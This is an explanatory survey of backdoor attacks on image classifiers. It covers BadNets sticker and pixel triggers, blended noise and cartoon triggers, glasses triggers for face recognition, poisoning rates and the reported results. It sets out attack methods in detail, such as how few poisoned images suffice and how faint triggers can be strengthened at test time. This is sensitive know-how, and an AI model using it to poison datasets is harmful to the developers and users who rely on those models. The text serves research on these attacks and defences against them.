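# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers: patch, blended, label-consistent and signal triggers, and what they taught

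## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and how is an attack measured?

A backdoor is a hidden association in a trained model between a particular pattern, the trigger, and an answer that an attacker chose in advance, the target label. An image classifier with a backdoor sorts ordinary photographs about as well as any other classifier of its kind, but gives the target label when a photograph carries the trigger. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which gave the threat its name, used the example of a stop sign that the classifier labels as a speed-limit sign when it has a yellow sticky note on it. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

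### How a classifier learns

An image classifier is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an image's pixel values and outputs a probability for each class, and the class with the highest probability is its answer. To set the weights, developers collect a training set of images, each with a label naming its class. They also choose a loss function, which assigns a penalty to the model's output for each image. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labelled class. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%.

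Training then proceeds by stochastic gradient descent, which repeats one small step. The program computes the loss on a small random batch of images, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in that direction. Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, ran 100,000 such steps with 50 images each on a set of 50,000, so each image was used about 100 times.

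This procedure computes the loss from whatever label is in the file, without checking whether the label is correct. As Tsipras and colleagues point out, images the model does badly on change the weights more than images it already gets right, so a few odd examples can have more influence than their number suggests.

### A small example, and two numbers

In a made-up example, a training set holds 50,000 photographs in ten classes of 5,000 each, and one class is "truck". An attacker picks 100 pictures from other classes, such as cats, ships and frogs, paints a small white square in the bottom right corner of each, changes the label to "truck" and puts them back. These poisoned images make up 0.2% of the set. The loss on them falls only when the predicted probability of "truck" rises, and the white square is the only feature they all share, so over many training steps the weights come to associate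 the square with that label.

The developer tests the finished model on 10,000 new photographs, 1,000 per class. It classifies 9,190 correctly, while a model trained on the untouched set would have classified 9,200 correctly. Its clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images it classifies correctly, is therefore 91.9% instead of 92%. Two models trained on the untouched set from different random starting weights can easily differ by more than that, and the developer has no such model to compare with anyway.

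The attacker can run a different test. He paints the square on the 9,000 test photographs that do not show trucks, and the model answers "truck" for 8,550 of them. That is an attack success rate of 95%. In symbols:

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

Here x is a test image and y its true label, T is the operation that adds the trigger, f is the trained model and t is the target label. Tsipras and colleagues define the rate this way. The condition after the bar excludes real trucks, which a good model would label as trucks with or without the square. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits this condition and calculates the rate over all test images. The difference is slight for a strong attack but large for a failed one. Suppose a model with no backdoor labels 90 of the 9,000 other pictures and 920 of the 1,000 real trucks as trucks,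 with or without the square. The conditional formula gives 1% and the unconditional one gives 10.1%, and a reader could mistake the second figure for evidence of a weak backdoor.

Papers also differ in smaller ways. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) study face recognition for door locks and payments, and accept a match only if the model's probability for it exceeds 0.85. They also test with a wrong key, a pattern other than the attacker's own, which should not trigger the backdoor. Gu and colleagues report the error rate against the attacker's intended labels instead of a success rate, so a low error means a strong attack. Some of their attacks have no single target label and instead make the model classify each digit as the next one up.

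Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy means much alone. A model that answers "frog" to every picture has an attack success rate of zero for the target "truck", but a clean accuracy of only 10%. Papers often leave out one of the two measures. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that about 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences reported attack success rate. Only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

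An attacker also cares whether a person or program inspecting the training set would notice the poisoned images. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) treats this as a third risk, alongside the risk of error on clean images and the risk that the backdoor works. It is harder to quantify than the other two, and only 9 of the 183 defence papers quantified it.

### Why a clean test finds nothing

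The developer's 10,000 test photographs contain no white squares. The backdoor changes the model's output only on images that have one, so the test can't reveal it. A larger clean test would only measure accuracy on clean images more precisely. The attacker also wants the model to pass the test. Gu and colleagues' definition of the attack requires the model to reach the accuracy that the user demands on a private validation set, because the user would otherwise reject it.

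It is impractical for the developer to find a trigger by blind guessing. A three-by-three-pixel colour patch has 27 values, each between 0 and 255, so there are roughly 10^65 possible patterns in one corner alone. Near-copies of the real trigger may also work, but they make the search only somewhat easier. The developer also can't assume that the trigger is a patch.

### Three ways in

Modern datasets and models are so large that few developers can gather all their own images and pay for all their own training. *DeBackdoor* (2025) describes how most developers turn to online datasets, outside training companies and repositories of finished models. Each option gives someone else a different amount of control, which creates an opening for attackers.

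In a data-poisoning attack, the developer trains the model, but some of the training images come from outside or were slipped in by an insider on the collection team. The attacker controls those images and perhaps their labels. The developer controls the network, the training procedure and the weights, and can inspect and clean the data. Papers differ on what the attacker knows and can change. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker knows neither the network nor the other training images, and can add only a small number of images. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*, let the attacker alter some images of one class but not change any labels. Tsipras and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the network design and training method and has access to similar data. They argue that this is reasonable because most developers use standard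 designs and public datasets exist for most kinds of image.

In outsourced training, the user sends a dataset and a description of the network to a cloud service, which returns the weights. A dishonest service can add poisoned images, change settings such as the learning rate (the size of each training step), or set weights by hand. It cannot see the user's validation set, and it cannot change the network's architecture, because the user specified it and would notice. This prevents the attacker from adding a second network to detect the trigger, so the same weights that recognise trucks and frogs must also recognise the trigger. The user can examine or retrain the returned model but cannot see what data the service trained it on.

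When a user gets **a downloaded model** from an attacker, the attacker has controlled its data, architecture, training and weights before publishing it. The user controls only what happens afterwards, such as processing the images before they reach the model. Many users adapt the model to their own task by transfer learning, usually retraining only some of its layers, and the attacker then needs the backdoor to survive the retraining. A user who reaches the model only through an online interface cannot change its weights.

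These situations are realistic. Among the practitioners surveyed for *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), 48.1% retrained models from third parties, and only 24.3% used no third-party models.

The attacker's power grows from the first situation to the last. An attack that needs only poisoned images therefore also works for a dishonest training service or a model's publisher, as Li and colleagues observe, but one that needs control of the weights does not work for someone who can only add images to a dataset. The defender's access shrinks in the same order, so a defence that needs only the finished model can be used in every situation, while one that cleans training data cannot help someone who never sees the data.

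### Backdoors and adversarial examples

Adversarial examples, probably the best-known weakness of image classifiers, are images with slight, often invisible changes that make a model misclassify them. A backdoor attack looks similar, since in both cases someone alters a test image and the model gives a wrong answer. With adversarial examples, the attacker searches for a change that fools an honestly trained model, typically by querying it many times or following its gradients. A backdoor attacker instead interferes with training so that the model responds to a trigger chosen beforehand, which removes the need to search afterwards.

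Backdoors and adversarial examples overlap. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model with no backdoor on many different images, so at test time it behaves much like a trigger. But the perturbation has to exploit the model's existing weaknesses, whereas a backdoor attacker can choose a pattern, such as a sticky note or a cartoon, and make the model learn it. Gu and colleagues compare adversarial examples to bugs, and expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone fixes the bugs, because classifiers are meant to recognise particular features of an image and respond to them.

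Backdoors also differ from the older kind of data poisoning, which corrupts training data to make the model worse overall. An ordinary accuracy test exposes this damage.

### Labels, and what a percentage is a percentage of

In the truck example, the attacker labeled images of cats and frogs as "truck". This is a dirty-label attack, in which the labels of the poisoned images don't match their content, and anyone who looks through the images can see the mismatch. In a clean-label attack, also called label-consistent, every poisoned image keeps a label that looks correct. The attacker would put white squares only on images of trucks. But the model can then lower its loss by learning what trucks look like, so relying on the square helps much less.

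The poisoning rate is the number of poisoned images as a share of the training data. Papers on dirty-label attacks usually measure it over the whole training set. Clean-label attackers poison only the target class, so Barni and colleagues and Tsipras and colleagues measure it over that class. For example, 100 poisoned truck images are 2% of a class of 5,000 and 0.2% of a training set of 50,000. In a balanced ten-class set the two rates differ by a factor of ten, so comparing them directly can make a clean-label attack appear to use ten times as many poisoned images as it does.

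When the poisoning rate is measured over the whole training set, clean-label attacks are limited to low rates if there are many classes, because they poison only images of the target class. In a dataset with a hundred equal classes, they can poison at most 1% of the images. Abad and colleagues tried to compare attacks at equal rates, but on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, they could not match the rates of the dirty-label attacks even by poisoning an entire class. The rate also depends slightly on whether the attacker replaces images or adds them. Gu and colleagues add poisoned copies and keep the originals, so a nominal 10% is about 9% of the enlarged set.

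### The usual datasets and the four families

Backdoor studies often use three public datasets. MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, all small and greyscale (LeCun, Cortes and Burges, *The MNIST Database*). CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in colour, each 32 pixels square, divided evenly among ten classes of animals and vehicles (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, has 51,840 images in 43 classes of very unequal size, taken from about ten hours of video filmed from a moving car (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, *Man vs. Computer*, 2012).

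Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are easy datasets by current standards. The percentages reported in results on them are weaker evidence about large, realistic models than they appear to be.

Most of the field's vocabulary comes from four families of trigger published between 2017 and 2019. They differ in how and where the attacker alters the image, how strong the alteration is (the trigger strength), and whether the label changes. An attacker can keep the trigger faint in the training set, where people may inspect the images, and make it stronger at test time.

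| Family | What the attacker changes | Where in the image | Does the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (Gu and colleagues) | A small pattern or sticker covers the original pixels | One spot, such as a corner or the face of a road sign | Yes, in most cases to a single target label |
| Blended (Chen and colleagues) | Each pixel becomes a weighted mix of the original and a second picture | The whole image, or only the area of an accessory such as glasses | Yes, to the target label |
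| Label-consistent (Tsipras and colleagues) | A slight distortion makes the image harder to classify, and a small pattern goes on top | Distortion across the image, pattern in one corner or all four | No |
| Signal (Barni and colleagues) | A faint ramp or wave of brightness is added to the pixel values | The whole image | No |

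## What did BadNets show with a small patch?

Gu and colleagues asked whether a dishonest training service could return a classifier that passes the customer's accuracy test but responds to a secret trigger. They called such a classifier a BadNet. Their triggers were a few bright pixels or a picture of a sticker, which replaced part of the image. They tested these triggers on handwritten digits and then on photographs of American road signs.

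### The attack, step by step

Gu and colleagues copied randomly chosen training images, pasted the trigger onto the copies and changed their labels. They added the copies to the original training set and trained the network on all of it.

The original images stay in the training set, so the model trains on two versions of the same picture. A handwritten 7 is labeled 7, and a copy with a bright pixel in the corner is labeled, say, 8. The pixel is the only difference between the two, so the model can fit both labels only by using it.

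Gu and colleagues left the network's architecture unchanged. But in some of the digit attacks they had to change the step size and the number of images per batch to get the training error to converge, which only an attacker who runs the training can do.

### One network in place of three

An attacker who could design the network could easily add a backdoor. He could leave the ordinary classifier unchanged, build a second network that only detects the trigger, and add a final layer that overrides the classifier when the trigger is present. To make the model read every digit as the next one up, he could use two copies of the classifier, one with its labels shifted by one, and a third network that chooses between them based on whether the trigger is present.

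But the customer fixes the architecture, so Gu and colleagues asked whether an ordinary network could imitate the larger design through its weights alone.

### Handwritten digits

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST and a standard small network with two convolutional layers (layers that slide small filters across the image) followed by two fully connected ones. Trained on clean data, it misread 0.50% of clean test digits. They used two triggers in the bottom right corner of the image, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels. They checked that this corner was always dark in the clean images, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. That also made the triggers unusually easy to learn, since bright pixels there appeared only in images with a trigger.

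In the single-target attack, the model was trained to read one chosen digit as another when the pixel was present. Gu and colleagues trained a model for each of the 90 possible pairs. The least successful attack, which turned 1 into 5, failed on 0.09% of triggered images. That is roughly one image, since MNIST's test set has only about a thousand of each digit. Error on clean digits ranged from 0.45% to 0.67% across the 90 models, and even the worst made only about 17 more mistakes per 10,000 digits than the network trained without the backdoor.

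In the all-to-all attack, a harder test, the model should label a triggered digit i as i + 1. It failed to do so on 0.56% of triggered images, and its error on clean images was 0.48%, slightly below the honest network's. An ordinary network could therefore learn the same behavior as the three-part design, at least on digits.

The two attacks demand different things of the network, and a little algebra shows why. Take the simplest kind of classifier, a linear one, which computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the pixels and picks the class with the highest score:

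s_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k

Here x is the image, and w_k and b_k are the weights and the constant for class k. If the corner is always dark, lighting it up adds the same amount, c_k, to the score of class k whatever the digit is. To send every triggered image to one target label, training only has to make c_k large for that label. For the all-to-all attack, a 0 that the model normally reads correctly must become a 1, which requires

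c_1 − c_0 > s_0(x) − s_1(x) > 0

So c_1 must be larger than c_0. By the same reasoning, c_2 must be larger than c_1, and so on up to c_9. But c_0 must also be larger than c_9, because a triggered 9 has to become a 0. No set of numbers can satisfy all ten conditions, so a linear classifier can't learn the all-to-all attack. A network that does learn it must combine the trigger with what it recognises in the rest of the image. This may be why the all-to-all error was close to the network's ordinary error rate, since a network that misreads a digit will usually choose the wrong target label too.

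The easier attack also works on models simpler than deep networks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) put a white three-by-three square in the bottom right corner of images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, and relabelled those images as class 0. They trained two linear classifiers and a random forest (which combines the predictions of many decision trees) on 8,000 images from each set. With 5% to 20% of the whole training set poisoned, the attack success rate ranged from 96.7% to 100%.

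In experiments from 2023, Abad and colleagues varied the colour, size and position of a square patch. In the corners of MNIST images, black patches worked poorly because they looked like the background, while white ones worked well. Patches in the middle of the image, where the digit is, had to be larger to have much effect. But triggers can also work without an empty background. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) includes attacks on colour photographs and traffic signs in which the trigger brightens one pixel by 75 steps out of 255, and these attacks succeeded about 90% of the time.

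### Stop signs

Road signs are a more realistic test because they appear at many sizes and angles in images from a car's camera, and the system has to find a sign before it can classify it. Gu and colleagues used the detector Faster R-CNN, in which one network extracts features from the whole image, a second proposes boxes that might contain an object, and a third classifies what is in each box. They trained it on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, grouped into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs.

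The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. The dataset includes a box around every sign, which Gu and colleagues used to position and scale the sticker. They had no record of each sign's angle, so they could not tilt the sticker to match.

For each sticker they trained one detector to read stop signs as speed-limit signs. All three did so for more than 90% of stop signs with the sticker on them. The results, in per cent, were:

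| | Honest detector | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs with the sticker, read as speed limits | not reported | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| Clean stop signs, read correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs, read correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs, read correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average over clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |

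A sticker might confuse an honest detector too, so the 90.3% in the top row needs a comparison. In another BadNets experiment, the honest detector correctly identified 81.3% of stop signs with the yellow square, so it can have misread at most 18.7% as speed limits. The backdoor therefore accounts for at least 71 of the 90.3 percentage points.

That other experiment was a random-target attack, meant to make the detector wrong without choosing a specific wrong answer. Gu and colleagues gave each poisoned sign a randomly chosen incorrect label. The resulting detector correctly classified only 1.3% of signs with the yellow square, against 82.0% for the clean detector. Guessing among the three classes would have been right about a third of the time. To do so much worse than that, the detector must still have recognised the sign and then given one of the other two answers, much as the digit network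 had to recognise a 7 before it could label it an 8.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. All the stickers in its training images had been added with software, so the photograph shows that a physical object can trigger a backdoor learned from edited images. But a single photograph gives little evidence of how often the attack would work from a moving car, in rain or at dusk.

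BadNets also found filters and neurons in the models that responded to the trigger. The road-sign backdoor partly survived when the detector was retrained on Swedish signs.

### Does clean accuracy really hold up?

Gu and colleagues state that accuracy on clean images drops by less than 1% for the detector with the yellow square, and average accuracy did fall only from 90.0% to 89.3%. The detector with the flower improved slightly, but the one with the bomb lost 2.9 points. Gu and colleagues call the random-target detector's accuracy only marginally lower, though it fell by 3.6 points.

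In the detector with the bomb trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs dropped from 88.3% to 76.3%, which roughly doubled the error rate on them. Overall accuracy fell by only 2.9 points, whereas a plain mean of the three classes would have fallen by 4.3. The numbers in the table fit a weighted average in which speed-limit signs count for a little over a fifth and warning signs for nearly half.

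Speed limit was the target label, and accuracy on it fell with all three stickers, while accuracy on warning signs rose each time. With only one detector per sticker, it is hard to tell whether the attack caused the drop or whether it was ordinary variation between training runs. The attack does look like the cause, perhaps because the poisoned stop signs made the detector worse at recognizing real speed-limit signs. A customer who checks only overall accuracy would probably accept these models. One who checks each class has a better chance of noticing a problem, but still no way of knowing what it is.

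Later work mostly supports the claim about averages. Abad and colleagues trained backdoored versions of four well-known networks on three datasets, poisoning 0.5% to 2% of the whole training set. In nearly every combination, average clean accuracy fell by less than one point. The largest drop was about two points, from 83.96% to 81.90%, for a ResNet on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The drop tended to grow with the poisoning rate. These are again averages over all classes, so they don't show whether accuracy falls more on the target class than on the others.

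Khan and Abusaqer ran a comparison that helps to explain why thousands of wrong labels do so little harm in the patch attack. They also gave random wrong labels to the same share of images without adding a patch. At 20%, this cut the accuracy of logistic regression, one of their linear classifiers, on clean MNIST digits from 90.1% to 83.0%. With the patch on 20% of the images, accuracy was 89.8%. The comparison isn't perfect, since the patch attack used one wrong label and the other used many. But random wrong labels probably do more harm because nothing distinguishes those images from the rest, so their labels conflict with what the model learns from the correct ones. When a patch marks the mislabelled images, the model can fit them by learning to link the patch to the wrong label, with almost no change to how it classifies ordinary digits.

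### How many poisoned images does it take?

BadNets left mostly open how few poisoned images the attack needs. On MNIST, Gu and colleagues compared training sets in which 10%, 33% and 50% of the images were poisoned. With more poisoned images, the attack failed less often on triggered digits, but the model made more mistakes on clean ones. The attack already worked at 10%, the lowest rate they tested. They had little reason to go lower, because in their scenario the attacker runs the training and can add as many images as he likes, and the customer never sees them.

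The number of poisoned images matters a lot for an attacker who can only secretly add images to someone else's dataset. Ten per cent of MNIST is 6,000 mislabelled digits, and a person looking through the data would soon find some.

Tsipras and colleagues repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 to find out how few poisoned images it needs. They put a black-and-white three-by-three pattern in the corner of randomly chosen images, gave them the target label, and trained a standard residual network, a common type of deep image classifier, with its design and training settings unchanged. About 75 poisoned images were enough for a very effective attack. That is 0.15% of the 50,000 training images, less than a sixtieth of the lowest rate in BadNets. The experiment also shows that the attacker doesn't have to control the training, or tune it as Gu and colleagues sometimes did. Most of the 75 images were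 still plainly mislabelled, though.

Seventy-five is not a general threshold. When Abad and colleagues poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, or 500 images, a black patch 6% as wide as the image gave an attack success rate of only about 40% on a ResNet. Widening the patch to 8% raised the rate above 90%. Across their experiments, patch size mattered more than the poisoning rate. They started from pretrained networks and kept most of the layers fixed, whereas Tsipras and colleagues trained every layer from scratch. Fixing the layers left little room for new filters to develop for the patch, and Abad and colleagues concluded that the attack works better when more of the network can change.

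The position of the patch mattered too, and the best position depended on the dataset. On TinyImageNet, patches in the corners mostly failed and patches in the middle worked, the reverse of what happened with small patches on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *Supplementary Material of "BackdoorBench"* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), the companion to a public benchmark of attacks and defences, likewise reports that success varied more across datasets for the BadNets patch than for any other attack tested. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the patch did worse on GTSRB traffic signs than on CIFAR-10. A larger patch made the attack stronger but easier for defences to find.

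The white corner square has since become a standard test case. Researchers usually simplify the original single-target attack by stamping images from every class and giving them all one target label. They often poison far more of the data than the attack needs. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), for instance, includes 200 CIFAR-10 models with a three-by-three white patch and poisoning rates between 5% and 50% of the training set. Even the lowest rate is about thirty times the rate that was enough for Tsipras and colleagues on the same dataset.

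## What changed when the trigger was blended into the whole image?

A few months after BadNets, Chen and colleagues made the trigger harder to see by faintly blending a second picture into the whole image. They also assumed a much weaker attacker than BadNets did, one who can only slip a few images into someone else's dataset and doesn't know the network or the other images. This attacker can't check that his trigger never occurs naturally, whereas Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner where they put theirs was dark in the digit images.

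In one example, a company uses face recognition instead of staff badges. An attacker wants the system to recognise him as an employee who has access to most rooms.

### The blending rule

The poisoned image x′ is a weighted average of the original image x and a pattern k of the same size:

x′ = αk + (1 − α)x

The blend ratio α sets the strength of the trigger. At α = 0 the photograph is unchanged, and at α = 1 only the pattern is left.

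Suppose a pixel in the photograph has a brightness of 100 on a scale of 0 to 255, the pattern has 250 at the same spot, and α is 0.2. The new value is 0.2 × 250 + 0.8 × 100 = 130, so the pixel becomes 30 levels brighter. The change is α(k − x), where k is the pattern's value and x is the photograph's, so it depends on both. If the pixel had been 250, it would have stayed at 250. No pixel can change by more than 51 levels at α = 0.2, or by more than about 5 at α = 0.02.

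Chen and colleagues used two patterns, a cartoon of Hello Kitty and an image of random noise with each pixel value drawn uniformly from 0 to 255. At α = 0.2, the cartoon is visible on a face like a watermark, but the noise is hard to notice. An attacker can therefore blend the noise in more strongly before anyone becomes suspicious.

Blending hides the pattern, but the poisoned images still have the wrong labels. The attacker blends the pattern into a photograph of some other person, then labels the result with the name of the employee he wants to impersonate. This is still a dirty-label attack, so someone who compared the faces with the names could find the poisoned images however faint the pattern was.

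### The face-recognition test

The images came from YouTube Aligned Face, a set of video frames cropped and aligned around people's faces. Chen and colleagues dropped everyone with fewer than 100 images, which left 1,283 people and about 600,000 images. They held back ten images of each person for testing and took the images to be poisoned from a separate part of the data, so that the attacker used none of the developer's images.

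DeepID, a nine-layer face-recognition network, was trained from scratch on images of 47 by 55 pixels. Without poisoning, it recognised 97.83% of the test faces, where a match counted only if its probability was above 0.85.

To measure attack success, they blended the pattern into every ordinary face image they had. They varied the blend ratio separately in training and at test. The main results, in per cent, were:

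| Pattern | Blend in training | Poisoned images | Clean accuracy | Success at test blend 0.1 | Success at 0.2 | Success at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 115 | 97.26 | 37.26 | 83.00 | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 577 | 97.13 | 92.96 | 99.89 | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 1,154 | 95.59 | 94.01 | 99.92 | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 115 | 97.73 | 24.20 | 75.44 | not reported |
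| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 577 | 97.61 | 83.69 | 99.61 | not reported |
| Noise | 0.1 | 115 | 97.81 | 3.38 | 38.48 | 68.88 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 1,154 | 96.91 | 44.90 | 95.63 | 100 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 115 | 97.82 | 1.83 | 53.74 | 97.43 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 577 | 97.73 | 6.80 | 75.02 | 99.97 |
| Noise | 0.2 | 1,154 | 97.72 | 14.17 | 93.15 | 100 |

Adding 115 training images blended with noise at α = 0.2 gave the attack a 97.43% success rate on test images blended at α = 0.5. Accuracy on clean images was almost identical to that of a model trained without the poisoned images.

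Clean accuracy fell noticeably only with 1,154 poisoned images, and it fell most when the pattern was faintest. It dropped to 95.59% with Hello Kitty blended at 0.02, which doubled the error rate, but hardly changed with noise blended at 0.2. This fits Khan and Abusaqer's comparison of patched images with randomly mislabelled ones. At 0.02, the pattern changes each pixel by at most five levels and barely distinguishes the poisoned faces from ordinary ones, so many of the poisoned faces probably act like plain labelling errors.

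### Faint in training, strong at test

The most influential result in the table is that the trigger does not need to be equally strong in training and at test. With Hello Kitty blended at 0.02 into 115 training images, the attack worked on 83% of faces when the test blend was 0.2, ten times as strong. Noise blended at 0.2 in training worked about half the time at a test blend of 0.2, but nearly always at 0.5. In every row, a stronger test blend gave a higher success rate. When Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned models the pattern alone, a blend of 1, the models always predicted the target label.

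This suits the attacker well, since he chooses when to show the strong trigger and only has to show it once.

A linear classifier shows why extra strength can help. Let D be the target label's score minus the score of the person's real name, so that the target wins when D is above zero. The scores are weighted sums of the pixels plus a constant, so blending two images also blends their values of D:

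D(x′) = αD(k) + (1 − α)D(x)

On an ordinary photograph the real name scores higher, and D(x) might be −4. If training has tied the pattern to the target label, D(k) might be 16. Then D(x′) = 20α − 4. At a blend of 0.1 this is −2 and the attack fails. Above 0.2 it is positive and keeps growing, because a stronger blend adds more of the pattern and also fades the face that supports the real name. DeepID isn't linear, so this explains the trend in the table but can't predict the numbers.

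The effect has held up in later work. *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, by Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), varied the trigger's strength in both training and testing for seven kinds of attack, including blends of Hello Kitty and of noise. Models trained on faint triggers usually responded to stronger ones, unless the training trigger was too faint to learn. *Checkerboard* (2026), a clean-label attack, used 20 poisoned images and a training trigger of 4 brightness levels out of 255. It succeeded 37.47% of the time when the test trigger had the same strength, and 95.92% of the time when the test trigger was raised to 10 levels.

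The reverse works much less well. Lin and colleagues found that models trained on strong triggers often failed to respond to faint ones, which they describe as overfitting. The 2017 table already suggests this. With 1,154 noise images and a test blend of 0.1, the attack succeeded 44.90% of the time when the training blend was 0.1, but only 14.17% when it was 0.2. An attacker who doesn't know how strong the trigger will appear at test time can mix strengths in training. On CIFAR-10, the best attack with a single training opacity succeeded only 10.61% of the time at its least favourable test opacity, and mixing opacities of 0.1 and 1.0 raised this worst-case rate to 92.77%. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues prove for simple models that attack success peaks at some training strength and then declines.

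### How specific is the association?

A model might learn a cruder rule than the attacker intended, such as giving the target label to any face with a strange overlay. Chen and colleagues tested for this with wrong keys, such as a different pair of glasses. They dropped the 0.85 threshold for this test, so even a low-confidence prediction of the target label would have counted as a success. The wrong keys had a 0% success rate in every experiment.

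That rules out the crude rule, and it means a stranger can't get through the door by putting on just any pair of glasses. But the result is a little less impressive than it looks, because the model has 1,283 possible names to output. If a wrong key only made the output random, the model would name the target less than 0.1% of the time.

The wrong keys were also patterns the researchers had picked, and an attacker who searches for a substitute can do better. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) used the model's gradients to find changes that look unlike the original trigger but produce the target label. On a CIFAR-10 model with a blended backdoor, the original trigger worked on 83.98% of images and the substitutes on 99.53%. They computed a separate substitute for each image, changing pixel values by up to 32 levels out of 255. Abad and colleagues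 acknowledge that ordinary adversarial examples can also produce a chosen label, so they steered their search towards the backdoor direction, which is the average shift the real trigger causes in the network's internal activations. The wrong-key test is good evidence that other patterns won't set off the backdoor by accident, but it doesn't show that only one pattern can set it off.

Some changes to the trigger also weaken an attack more than others. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, found that attacks trained with a fixed trigger can fail when its appearance or position at test differs from training. In face recognition, Pasquini and Bohme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, found that the attack was weakest when they moved the trigger or covered part of it, and they confirmed the pattern with real objects.

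### Glasses as a trigger

Blending a cartoon into a whole image is easy in a digital file but hard to do in front of a camera, so Chen and colleagues also tried triggers that a person could wear. They applied the blending rule only to the pixels that a pair of glasses covers. At α = 1 the glasses hide those pixels completely, so the trigger is a glasses-shaped patch.

They used pictures of purple sunglasses and of reading glasses with thin black frames. When the glasses were solid and medium-sized, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90% for either pair. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, repeated the sunglasses attack on DeepID with 100 images of each of 1,283 people. They added the sunglasses to images of 180 people and relabelled those images. The attack succeeded 100% of the time, and clean accuracy was 97.8%.

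Chen and colleagues then blended the glasses into the training images at a ratio of 0.2, which made them hard to see, and used solid glasses at test time. With medium or large purple sunglasses, 57 poisoned images were still enough for more than 90% success. The black frames did far worse, with 7.25% success for large frames in 57 images and 22.13% for medium frames in 115. They needed roughly ten times as many poisoned images to match the sunglasses. With 577 images, every pair of glasses worked more than 90% of the time.

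Chen and colleagues suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the area around the eyes. Area can't be the whole explanation, since the thin frames did about as well when they were opaque. The model could learn a small trigger or a faint one from 57 images, but a trigger that was both small and faint probably changed the images too little. The sunglasses and the thin frames also differ in colour, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of area.

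A simple statistical check missed the faint glasses too. Chen and colleagues averaged all the training images, measured how far each one was from that average and removed the most distant 5%, none of which were poisoned.

### Fifty photographs

For a more realistic test, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends wearing a real pair of black sunglasses and then a real pair of red-framed reading glasses. They photographed each friend from five angles in each pair, producing 50 photographs without digital editing.

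The researchers tested one person at a time. For each pair of glasses, the poisoned images were the 20 photographs of the other four people, plus up to 180 faces from the dataset with the same glasses blended in digitally. The test images were the five photographs of the person left out, whose face the model had never been trained on.

With only 40 poisoned images, 20 real and 20 edited, the sunglasses worked every time for two of the five people. For the other three, success stayed below 100% even with 200 poisoned images. The reading glasses were less reliable. With 80 poisoned images, at least one of the five photographs of each person fooled the model. Solid glasses in the edited images generally worked better than blended ones, but the attack still succeeded only 40% of the time for one person in reading glasses with 200 poisoned images.

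These percentages come from five photographs per person, so a single photograph changes the rate by 20 points. The test is still much stronger than the BadNets test on a single stop sign, because it covers several people and angles, and some photographs worked even when they showed little more than the side of the glasses. But this attack needed real photographs of the glasses as well as edited images, while the BadNets detector had trained only on edited images. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) later used seven objects and 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers.

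### An attack keyed to one face

The attacks so far let anyone who has the trigger impersonate the target. An attacker who wants access only for himself can use his own photograph as the key. Chen and colleagues chose a face image at random and made five copies, adding different random noise of at most five brightness levels per pixel to each. They labelled the copies with another person's name and added them to the training set.

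The model gave the target label to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies every time, with a probability of almost 1. The result was the same in all ten repetitions, which used different faces and targets. Clean accuracy stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%. When a photograph of someone else was used as a wrong key, the attack's success rate was 0%.

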